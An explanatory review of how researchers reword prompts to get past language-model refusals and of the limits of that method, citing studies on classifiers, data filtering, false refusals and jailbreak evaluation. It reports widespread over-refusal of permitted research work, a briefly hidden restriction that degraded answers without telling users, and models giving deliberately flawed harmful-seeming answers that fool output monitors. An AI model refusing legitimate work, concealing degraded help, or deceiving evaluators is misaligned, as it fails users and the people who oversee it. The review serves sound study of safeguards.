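# Prompting around content restrictions in language models, and its limits as a research method

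## What restricts a language model's output, and why do researchers try to prompt around it?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. A content restriction is anything a developer does to stop a model from producing certain content. Its most familiar sign is a refusal, a response that declines the request and provides none of the requested content. Developers intend to block help with weapons, abuse or self-harm, but the same restrictions also affect scholars of violence, hate speech and politics, whose material superficially resembles what developers want to block. Many of these scholars reword the request until the model complies, then treat the result as data. How far they can trust that data depends partly on the mechanism behind the refusal and partly on their research question.

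### The firearm-violence interviews

A University of Maryland study gives an idea of how much material researchers can lose to a restriction. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, tested whether language models could take over part of the analysis of interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. An anthropologist on the team interviewed each man for about an hour between 2013 and 2015, after his admission to a trauma centre in the Washington area. Social scientists "code" such transcripts, meaning that they label passages by theme, to compare what different people said about topics such as retaliation or masculinity. Three human coders had done this by hand, taking about 12 hours each, and had merged their 41 initial codes into 11.

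The team then gave the transcripts to two small models from Meta, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The team ran them on university servers to keep the interviews private. Over 118 experiments, it varied the wording of the prompt, the role it assigned to the model and how it split the transcripts, mostly into pieces about a paragraph long.

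On average, the models refused 44% of the requests in an experiment, but the rate varied widely with the set-up (standard deviation 25 percentage points). For some of the men, up to 65% of the account dropped out of the analysis. The most common justification was that the description of the shooting was too graphic. Others were that the content "promotes or glorifies violence" or would sexualise the survivors. The n-word, which the men did not use as an insult, "almost guaranteed refusal". Talk of sex and race, which were among the subjects of the original interviews, also triggered refusals. Zhu and colleagues sorted the justifications by keyword search, so the tally covers the stated reasons, which may not be what caused the refusals.

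Most of the prompts stated a research purpose, casting the model as an anthropologist analysing interviews to understand the experiences of gun violence survivors, but refusals still occurred. The paper gives no separate refusal rate for prompts without that framing, so it may have reduced refusals a little.

The share of refusals in an experiment had almost no correlation with the share of the human coders' themes that the models found, which suggests that the main themes also appeared in passages the models did process. If so, refusals had little effect on the list of themes, but the individual accounts in the refused passages were still lost. A count of how many men described a wish to retaliate could therefore be badly wrong.

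The 44% figure can't be assumed to hold for other models. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models nine harmless tasks, such as translation, to perform on harmful texts. Llama 3 produced harmful output on an average of 0.178 of the nine tasks per text, the lowest of any model, compared with 3.942 for the Chinese model Qwen3. Chu and colleagues consider Llama's reluctance a good thing, because they think a model should stop when a harmless task involves harmful text, as a professional translator might. The Maryland interviews show the drawback of this when a model cannot distinguish a call to violence from the testimony of a man who survived it. Newer models may do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that the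 company's own tests found very low refusal rates on benign prompts about sensitive subjects.

### Where a refusal comes from

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards as defence in depth, with layers of model training, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Other developers take much the same approach. The layers, in the order they act, are filtering of training data, training to refuse, standing instructions, and classifiers that check input and output text.

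Developers leave out some of the text they gather before training a model. Anthropic writes that it cleaned and filtered its data by several methods, "including deduplication and classification", but in that passage does not name any subjects it removed. Filtering produces no message, so a user who asks about something it removed gets a vague or mistaken answer and cannot easily tell whether filtering or an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge caused it.

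After a model has learned to continue text, its developer trains it to refuse some requests by training it on examples of good responses and then scoring its attempts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent a request seemed to express. The paper also shows the weakness of this method. When o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, was given two prompts that sought the same technical information in different words, it answered one in full and refused the other. This is why a researcher whose request has been refused might be tempted to reword it.

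Refusals of this kind also depend on chance. In *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »*, Guillaud (2026) describes an experiment in which the health-policy researcher Ryan McBain repeatedly asked a leading model the same sensitive questions about suicide. The model usually refused but occasionally answered. A researcher who rewords a refused prompt once and gets an answer may therefore have gotten it by chance rather than because of the new wording.

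The model receives the developer's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, before every conversation. They can change its behaviour without changing its parameters. Anthropic found that its new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and largely dealt with this by rewriting the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, while it worked on a fix in training. Researchers often use a model through the API, the interface for other programs, where they supply the system prompt themselves, so the behaviour they measure can differ from what users of the chat website see.

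Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that read requests to the main model or read its output. An output classifier blocks any output it flags as forbidden. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because a missed misuse could be catastrophic. The blocked queries included a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted from Fable 5 by about 85% in its tests. A study that counted blocked biology questions in July and again in late August would have recorded a large change that came from the classifier rather than the main model.

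According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an interview transcript can trigger a block even if the question about it is harmless. Anthropic also notes in a billing guide for developers that the API returns the same code, "refusal", for a classifier's block and for the model's own refusal. A separate field names the classifier, so a script that logs only the code can't distinguish the two.

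The source of the Maryland refusals is easier to identify. The team ran the models on its own machines and describes no separate filter, so the refusals came from the models' training.

### Partial answers and substitute models

In newer products a restriction often produces no refusal at all. Yuan and colleagues proposed to replace the old boundary with what they call safe completions, and OpenAI built the method into GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025. The model learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that stays within the safety rules, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During the later stage of training, each response earns a reward

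r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that a full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and a broad overview 0.6 and 1 (the figures are invented). The rewards are 0.09, 0.1 and 0.6. Training then pushes the model towards the overview.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's users, with two models that differed only in their safety training. The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on prompts with stated or strongly implied harmful intent. On that scale a bare refusal scores 1 and a response that meets part of the request scores 3. This is an improvement for users, and human reviewers agreed, but it makes the restriction harder for researchers to detect. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a question about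 the most effective strategies of car thieves, which OpenAI's policy allows the model to answer only with a broad overview of well-known methods. A criminologist who asks it will get a fluent partial answer, one that complies in form but hedges, softens or leaves out part of the request. Because the reply shows no sign of refusal, the criminologist may take it for everything the model can produce on the subject.

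Researchers outside OpenAI are also moving beyond bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this as a growing line of research and proposes steering models to give explanations and constructive alternatives when they decline.

Models also soften language where nobody has announced it. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 sentences from the web, each containing an expression from lists of slurs and slang. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each sentence three times, with no instruction about tone. Only 232 of the 70,041 paraphrases (about 0.3%) were refusals, so a study that measured restriction by refusals would have found almost none. But linguists also rated a sample on a four-step scale from polite to taboo, without knowing which sentences were paraphrases. On average, the paraphrases were closer to polite than the originals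 by 0.87 of a step for derogatory sentences and 1.7 steps for taboo ones.

The developer can also pass the request to another model. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would go to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), whichever model the user had picked. Later the same month, the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. A researcher who doesn't ask may mistakenly attribute all the answers in a conversation to the model they picked.

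Anthropic's apps show a notice and label the answer when they switch models, but the conversation then stays with the substitute until the user changes it back. One blocked question early in a long chat can therefore leave the substitute answering all the rest. The rules also vary from one version to the next. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions without a switch, while its successor, Opus 5.5, passes some of them to Opus 5.

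One restriction was briefly invisible to users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the documentation that the model would give less effective help with building frontier language models. The original wording, since replaced, was "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026), but critics objected in principle to a tool that might give weaker help without telling users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company apologised and made the restriction visible within days. Although the restriction was narrow, the episode showed that a developer can degrade answers without notice, and outsiders learned of this case because Anthropic had published it.

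### Prompt engineering and workarounds

Prompt engineering means wording and arranging a request so that the model does the task better. Most of it has nothing to do with restrictions. For example, the Maryland team found early on that the models often misread a request for "codes" as one about slang and coded language, so it asked for "themes" in most of its prompts.

A workaround is a prompt reworded or reframed so that a model answers a request it refused when asked plainly. Researchers compare it with the plain prompt, which is the request as they would put it if there were no restrictions. Some researchers call the practice "step-around prompting". If the developer intended the restriction, security specialists call the workaround a jailbreak. Often the developer did not intend it. Meta presumably has no objection to a list of themes from a hospital interview, so most of the Maryland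 refusals would be false refusals, meaning refusals of requests that the developer's own policy allows. The same rewording can correct a false refusal or bypass an intended restriction, and the researcher cannot always tell which from the refusal alone.

### What the researcher wants to know

If a model refuses to summarise a survivor's account of being shot, the refusal is either an obstacle to the research or a finding, depending on the target quantity (the exact figure the study sets out to estimate).

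Some researchers use the model as a tool for analyzing sensitive material. They want to measure something outside the model, such as the share of survivors who wanted revenge, and each refusal leaves them with missing data. This can bias their results because models refuse more often for some groups and subjects than for others. But these studies don't depend on how the model normally answers. A reworded prompt serves the researchers' purpose if it gets the passage coded correctly, which they can check against a human coder's work. They can also use another tool instead.

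Others study what the model would say, such as whether it is hostile to a minority or leans toward one party. "Would say" has two meanings that are easily confused. It can refer to how the product behaves as people use it, in which case a refusal is one of the model's answers and should be counted. It can also refer to what the model would say without its restrictions. A refusal is then a missing value, and it remains an open question whether rewording the prompt uncovers an existing answer or produces a new one. Ferrara and colleagues wanted to measure the default behaviour, so they told the model nothing about style. If they had asked it to keep the slurs, they would have measured how well it follows that instruction.

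A third group of researchers studies the restrictions themselves. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts models' refusals of unsafe requests into types, so that others can judge whether refusals are clear and consistent across kinds of harm. Researchers doing this work need to observe the refusal, so they would lose their data if they used a workaround to get an answer. They can still reword prompts as an experiment, changing one feature and recording whether the model still refuses. The public also has an interest in this work because the limits are set mostly by companies. Guillaud relays the journalist Arthur Holland Michel's warning that a model better at refusing harmful requests will also be better at suppressing ideas that threaten only the people who write the rules.

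A project's aim can change partway through. The Maryland team set out to code interviews, and the models' refusals hindered that work but became its main evidence about their guardrails. If the team had reworded its prompts until the 44% refusal rate fell to zero, it might have coded the interviews better, but it would have had no refusal rate to report unless it had also kept the results from the original prompts.

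## What can a prompt recover from a restricted model, and what can it not?

Whether the Maryland team could have reached a refusal rate of zero by rewording its prompts depends on why the models didn't answer. A prompt changes only the text a model reads, not its parameters or any filter that runs alongside it. Rewording can therefore recover suppressed content, which the model can produce but a restriction keeps from the user, though not absent content, which the model never learned.

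In practice, researchers run into four obstacles. The model may refuse something its developer allows, a classifier may block the text, training may have taught the model to withhold information it has learned, or the developer may have removed the material before training began. More than one of these can produce the same reply, and a better prompt helps with some more than others.

### Refusals of permitted requests

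Answers lost to false refusals should be the easiest to recover with a prompt, because the developer has no objection to them. Researchers estimate how common false refusals are by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The results differ so much between models and subjects that an overall rate would mean little.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts with alarming wording, false-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% for a small DeepSeek model to 40.7% for Airavata, a model from India. Llama 3 8B declined to help set up a website for debate about free speech. Naming a group could be enough to cause a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the Maryland study, refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that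 mentioned Latinos. Llama 3 8B refused a message that only expressed pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Models that refused more harmless prompts were not generally safer, since the false-refusal rate had almost no correlation across the 21 models with the rate at which they complied with harmful prompts (r = −0.03).

*SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a fixed set of benign prompts with a freshly generated one. Claude 3.5 refused about 32% of both, while the newer Qwen 3.5 models answered between 78% and 84%. Refusals are much rarer in some specialist fields. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark on the rules soldiers must follow, Qwen 3 Next refused 1.7% of the questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 1.1%. But the refused questions tended to concern the gravest matters, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees, so a scholar of war crimes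 would lose more than these averages suggest.

The widest spread comes from biology. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models in May 2026, five times each. The prompts came in sets of three that kept the task the same and changed only the protein. One version concerned an ordinary human protein, one a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. On the human proteins, four models refused nothing and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5%. To see whether a model distinguishes the levels of risk, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's index:

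J = (share of high-risk prompts refused) − (share of benign prompts refused).

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. Kimi K2.6 scored only 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038, so its refusals depended little on the protein's risk.

These rates depend on what each benchmark counts as benign, which may differ from the developer's policy. A benchmark would score Anthropic's early biology blocks on Fable 5 as mistakes, but the company had chosen them, so a clearer explanation from the user would not have corrected anything.

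### Does more context help?

When a model has misread a request, it makes sense to explain the request better, for instance by saying who is speaking in a transcript or what the answer is for. This is the mildest kind of rewording because it adds information without changing the task. However, the measured effects of added text are mixed.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open-weight models to rate how offensive or how polite texts were, and to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Most prompts also told the model whose judgement to imitate, such as that of a Black person, a Muslim or a woman. Adding an identity mostly increased refusals. On the offensiveness task, Llama 3 8B refused 23.5% of the time with an identity, 14 percentage points more than without one. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of the time with an identity and almost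 never without. Across models and tasks, the refusal rate averaged 14.7% for a Black identity and 4.2% for an able-bodied one.

Open-ended questions also drew more refusals than prompts that demanded only a label. But some of the refusals Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted were replies that the text could not be judged without more context. If the prompt permits only a label, a model that would have replied this way has to give a label instead, and its uncertainty goes unrecorded.

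Weidener and colleagues' original standing instruction simply asked the model to act as a helpful research assistant and answer as completely as possible. They also tried four other versions on five models, using 36 of the prompts. In the three non-Anthropic models, the refusal rate varied between versions by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points. Those three had refused fewer than 1% of prompts under the original instruction, so the changes can only have been increases.

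Extra warnings seem especially likely to backfire. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about a device for recording brain activity. The system was most accurate with the fullest context, but the paper cautions that added warnings can increase needless refusals, and it recommends choosing context relevant to the decision over supplying as much as possible. For the Maryland interviews, this would mean telling the model that the speaker survived the shooting he describes and leaving out a paragraph about the sensitivity of violence. Whether this would help is a guess until someone measures it, since stating a research purpose was not enough to prevent the refusals.

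### Blocks outside the model

A prompt that gets the main model to comply can still fail if a separate classifier blocks the text. With an output classifier, the model may already have written the answer before it is blocked. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, distinguishes system-level refusals, in which the user gets an error message or nothing, from model-level refusals, in which the model itself writes that it won't help. The open-source models in that study showed no sign of working filters, while the commercial ones had robust safeguards.

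The refusal rates of the Claude models in RefusalBench varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across all versions of the standing instruction. When three judge models sorted the reasons for 2,223 Claude refusals, 99.8% fell under "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues think this looks more like a filter with a few standard replies than a model weighing each case, but this is an inference. Thorough training could also produce uniform refusals, and the tests measured the model together with whatever Anthropic had placed around it.

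Refusals also depended on the model version. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused almost exactly the same prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more and answered none of the previously refused ones. Of those 23, 21 concerned ordinary human proteins, and the refusal rate for prompts about such proteins rose from about 33% to 77%. Since all three versions refused every high-risk prompt, Youden's index fell from 0.67 to 0.23. A biologist who switched to Opus 4.7 halfway through a project would have lost much of the data, even with the same prompts.

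*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations, and only two models refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, and Claude Fable 5 refused three different ones. Opus 5 mostly refused questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care, while all three of Fable 5's refusals concerned Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions. In each case the API returned an empty reply with the stop code "refusal", and did so again on a second attempt. When a model has been trained to refuse, it usually gives an explanation, and its response can vary between attempts, as it did with McBain's questions about suicide. The repeated empty replies therefore suggest that a classifier blocked the requests, but a researcher would need the API's separate field that names the classifier to confirm this.

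In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three such classifiers, all publicly available, on sentences from the web. One was from Meta, one from Alibaba and one from an academic project. They compared the results with those of a crude filter that flags any sentence containing a word from a list of sexual terms. Agreement with the filter, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.25 for Meta's classifier and 0.50 for each of the other two, so the classifiers partly tracked vocabulary. This is a problem for researchers who study abuse or sex work, because the words that trigger the block are often the data. If they substitute milder words, the model may reply, but it will be responding to a different text.

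### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

A model that withholds a fact can look much the same from the outside as one that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built both kinds and compared them. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The subject they wanted to keep out was biology that is harmless in itself but stands in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

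The team trained a baseline model on unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. For a second filtered model, they used a classifier to recheck the suspect documents from the final phase and removed only 5% of them. They also applied "circuit breaking", additional training that disrupts a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject, to the unfiltered model, which had already been trained on all the text.

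It was hard to test whether the models lacked the knowledge, because always picking the longest of the four answers on the standard test scored 46%, when blind guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which they compared the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options together. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, though their general knowledge was as good as the baseline's.

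The team showed the difference between suppressed and absent knowledge by training the models further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. This soon undid the effect of circuit breaking, and since the models had not been taught the biology again, they must have kept that knowledge all along. The filtered models did not improve. They also resisted relearning when the team trained them directly on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. If that much direct training only partly fills the gap, a cleverly worded prompt is very unlikely to fill it.

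A prompt can supply the missing material. On a set of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when given the summary of a paper that contained the answer. This is enough for a researcher who uses the model as a tool, for example to code interviews, because the researcher supplies the interviews anyway. It doesn't help a researcher find out what the model knows or would say on its own, because the answer comes from the text the researcher supplied.

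The experiment used one subject and small models that had not been trained as chatbots. It is hard to say how far the results apply to commercial models, because outsiders don't know what is missing from them. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but none said precisely what or how much they had removed.

Filtering also has limits. Other teams had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that exact facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, while a tendency such as rudeness or hostility needs no exact knowledge and can be picked up almost anywhere. This matters for social research because a filter might well leave a model ignorant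 of an extremist group's history but still able to write in a hostile tone.

Prompts can in principle recover suppressed content, but they do so unevenly, even within one model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), one prompting approach raised Claude Opus 5's rate of answering by 36.5 percentage points on requests for a bare verdict, but lowered it by 13.3 points on refused prompts from standard benchmarks, most of which were requests for something a person could act on. A researcher who relied on this approach would therefore collect a skewed set of answers.

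What a prompt can recover also depends on the model's version. In tests by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, refusals to rate offensive text fell from 87% in Llama 2 13B to 0.1% in Llama 3.2 3B, so anyone with a workaround for the older model would no longer have needed it. In Google's Gemma, refusals rose from about 0.2% in both first-generation models to between 2% and 13% in the second generation. A finding about what rewording can recover therefore soon goes out of date.

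### Whose words filters remove

Word lists like the one in *Deep Ignorance* remove some text by accident, and it may be as absent from a model as the material removed on purpose. Stranisci and colleagues studied who is likely to be affected. They ran four published filters on the sentences that mention gender or national origin in 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The filters were a list of slurs, the list of sexual words, and two classifiers for abusive language.

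The list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. The three classifiers that developers use to check live conversations tended to flag the same groups more often, so mentions of these groups can be filtered out twice, before training and again when someone asks about them. However, the list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of others, because it contains few slurs aimed at them. Results also depend heavily on which filter a developer chooses. The list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central Americans, while one of the abuse classifiers flagged 0.4%.

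The comparison covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the percentages show how groups differ within flagged text. They don't measure the share of all such sentences that a developer would lose.

Two linguistics students also marked which of 500 sentences they would remove, and they would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter. One filter had flagged a description of how doctors examine a wart. The figure may be inflated because the sample contained extra cases on which the automated systems disagreed, and two students can't represent the public. Still, the gap between the students and the filters is large enough to suggest that the filters discard a lot of harmless text.

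Nobody in this audit trained a model on the remaining documents, so the effect on a finished model can only be inferred. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about exact facts, the damage would be greatest for subjects with few documents to begin with, such as the local history of a small community. A historian might spend a long time rewording a question about that history that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

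### What an answer can still lack

Even when rewording gets the model to comply, the answer can keep the tone and judgement that training instilled, so it may be a poor example of what the researcher wanted.

Fiction is a good place to look for this because it asks the model to play a part rather than give advice, and models rarely refuse. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models of that year play 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each prompt cast the model as an expert actor and described the character and the scene. Other models listed the places where the performance didn't fit the character and deducted points for each. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good people and egoists.

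In one scene, a scheming queen tries to charm her way into a rival king's tower. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that did best with villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. Claude complied with the request but left out the manipulation. A researcher who collected such passages as examples of manipulative speech might conclude that manipulators are openly aggressive and so easy to spot.

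Villains scored about the same whether the prompt told the model that it was the character (2.61) or told it to play the character (2.60). Letting models reason before they wrote made no useful difference either.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness and so might make deceit hard to portray. They point out that Claude models do much worse with villains than their general reputation would predict. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored below all the Claude models, which fits this explanation less well. So does the result that "loyal" characters lost more points than "manipulative" ones at every moral level where both traits occurred, since developers are unlikely to train away loyalty. The study did not test the explanation directly by comparing the same models with and without safety training. Villains may simply be harder to write, and the models that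 scored the portrayals had also been through safety training. There is good evidence that the portrayals get worse, but not that safety training is the cause.

*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem in labelling, a task that many researchers give to models. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled Bengali social media posts by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. People labelled 500 of the same posts and found 46 hateful. On average, the models missed 79.9% of those 46. As with GPT-4o-mini's softened paraphrases, there was no refusal to alert researchers to the problem.

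Pramanik and colleagues attribute the models' failure to label posts as hateful mainly to the instructions, though they suggest at one point that safety training contributed. The instructions included a rule that unclear posts should get the label "No" for hatefulness and sarcasm, "Neutral" for sentiment and "Other" for topic. The prompt for the models also asked them to favour neutral labels where appropriate, and they did so in every task. They missed 75% of the sarcastic posts and 57% of the posts that people had filed under economy, technology, sports, education or international news. Safety training does not explain the missed sports posts, because developers don't train models to avoid sport.

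Claude labelled 26 posts hateful, while the other three models each labelled between 9 and 11, and its count of sarcastic posts nearly matched the human one. This is a further reason to doubt that safety training is the main cause. If it were, the model from a company known for its caution would be unlikely to come closest to the human count.

The instructions can't be the only cause, since the human annotators had the same rule for unclear posts and used it far less. The models may have found more of the posts unclear, perhaps because they had much less training text in this language than in English. A second run without the default labels would help separate these explanations. If the models then recognised sport and sarcasm but still missed most of the hate, safety training would be a much more likely cause.

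### Telling the four situations apart

Someone outside the company can rarely be certain why an answer is missing, but the four causes tend to leave different traces.

| Cause | What is missing | Can a prompt restore it? | How a researcher could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a request that its developer allows | An answer the model can give and the developer accepts | Sometimes. A relevant fact or a narrower answer format can help, but added context can also increase refusals | The developer's published policy permits the request, and the model answers similar prompts without the alarming word or group name |
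| A classifier blocks the text | An answer the main model may be willing to give, or has already written | Not by persuading the main model | The reply is empty or an error message, repeats on a second attempt, and may carry a field that names the classifier |
| Training taught the model to withhold the content | Nothing from the model's knowledge, only its expression | Partly. Success varies with the type of request and the version, and tone or judgement may stay altered | The model explains its refusal in words, the result can vary between attempts, and it may answer related questions that depend on the same knowledge |
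| The developer removed the material before training | The knowledge itself | No. A prompt can only supply the material from outside | Answers are vague or wrong without any refusal, scores are near chance on questions that are hard to guess, and they improve sharply when the prompt includes a source text. An ordinary gap in knowledge looks the same |

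## How accurate are the answers a workaround obtains?

When a workaround produces an answer, the researcher still has to check whether the answer is accurate. This is difficult on forbidden topics because few people can tell a correct answer from a plausible one. Security researchers were the first to face this problem. They wanted to know how much harm a jailbreak could do, but many of them counted every response without a refusal as a success.

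### Why forbidden answers are hard to mark

Researchers who treat every non-refusal as an answer can badly overcount the answers a workaround obtains. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to three open-weight models and scored the answers in several ways. For one jailbreak method, a rule that looked for stock refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes, while a judge model that graded the quality of the answers passed only 4 (2.7%). The team also read one model's 50 answers and found that 31 merely repeated the request.

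Grading for quality goes back to Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their judge, also a language model, gives each response

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. On 1,361 responses that people had also rated, this score was too high by 0.012 on average. A search for refusal phrases was too high by 0.484, about half the scale.

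But a convincing answer can still be false. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors that make it useless. These answers fooled every monitor in the study that judged only the output. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested five existing judging methods on 154 answers of this kind, and the methods passed between 57% and 96% of them. Souly and colleagues' method passed the most. On a separate set of 262 answers with human labels, the same method matched the labels 92% of the time, more often than any other method, possibly because the labelers couldn't spot subtle errors either.

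Wu and colleagues' own method looks up each step of an answer on the web. It rejected 22% to 51% of the sampled "successes" from three public benchmarks, but none from a fourth. It still passed 42% of the 154 flawed answers. Nobody had independently checked that all of those were wrong, so some may have deserved to pass.

Overall agreement with people can also overstate how accurate a judge is. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels. One of the two sets contained 330 responses, none of them refusals, and people had marked only 73 as successful jailbreaks. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them 78% of the time. One widely used judge agreed 85.5% of the time, but people had rejected about a third of the answers it passed. Mu notes that the human labels are imperfect too, since the people who labelled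 the other set did not always agree with each other.

### Harmless questions with known answers

Answers to forbidden questions are hard to mark, and there is usually no measure of how well the model would have answered without the restriction. A poor answer might therefore mean that the workaround made the model less accurate, or that the model was never good at the subject. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used school maths problems, competition maths and multiple-choice biology, and measured each model's accuracy before making it refuse.

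With Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the team either banned maths in the system prompt or trained the model on examples of refusals. The 70-billion-parameter version refused 99.6% of the school maths problems under the ban and 95.5% after the training. Neither treatment seems to have made the models worse in general. Once the smallest Llama refused maths, it still scored about the same as before on questions about the humanities and social sciences.

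An artificial ban may not behave like a real restriction, so the team also used the refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had another model rewrite maths problems so that the same sums concerned bombs or drugs instead of everyday goods, and Claude refused 92.8% of the rewritten problems. Because strange subject matter could itself cause mistakes, the team compared Claude's answers to these problems with its answers to a version about unicorns, potions and other harmless oddities.

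One wrong answer came from a problem that asked how much more one drug courier would earn than another after 20 shipments, with pay in kilograms. The model had solved the harmless version of the problem correctly. After a jailbreak overcame its refusal, it set out its working in detail but misapplied some of one courier's raises and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. Without an answer key, a reader would probably have taken this working for competent reasoning.

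### Calculating the jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues kept two things apart that a simple success rate mixes together: how often a jailbreak gets an answer, and how often the answer is right. In plain terms,

answer rate = answers obtained / questions asked

accuracy among answers = correct answers / answers obtained

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy among answers) / normal accuracy.

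The tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost in the answers a workaround obtains. Suppose a model normally gets 94% of 1,000 questions right, about what the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored on school maths. The model now refuses the subject, and a workaround yields 600 answers, 420 of them right. The answer rate is 60%, and the accuracy among answers is 420/600 = 70%. The tax is (0.94 − 0.70) / 0.94 = 25.5%.

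This calculation measures normal accuracy over all 1,000 questions but accuracy among answers over only 600. The comparison is unfair if the model tended to answer the easier questions. If the unrestricted model scores 98% on those 600, for example, the true tax is (0.98 − 0.70) / 0.98 = 28.6%, and the first figure understated it. Selection bias, the error that arises when the cases a study observes differ systematically from those it misses, can therefore distort the measure.

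The answer rate limits how large this error can be. In the example, the unrestricted model got 60 of the 1,000 questions wrong. If all 60 were among the 600 answered questions, its normal accuracy on those would be 90% and the true tax 22.2%. If none were, its normal accuracy would be 100% and the true tax 30%. A researcher can therefore place the tax between those two figures without knowing which questions the model answered.

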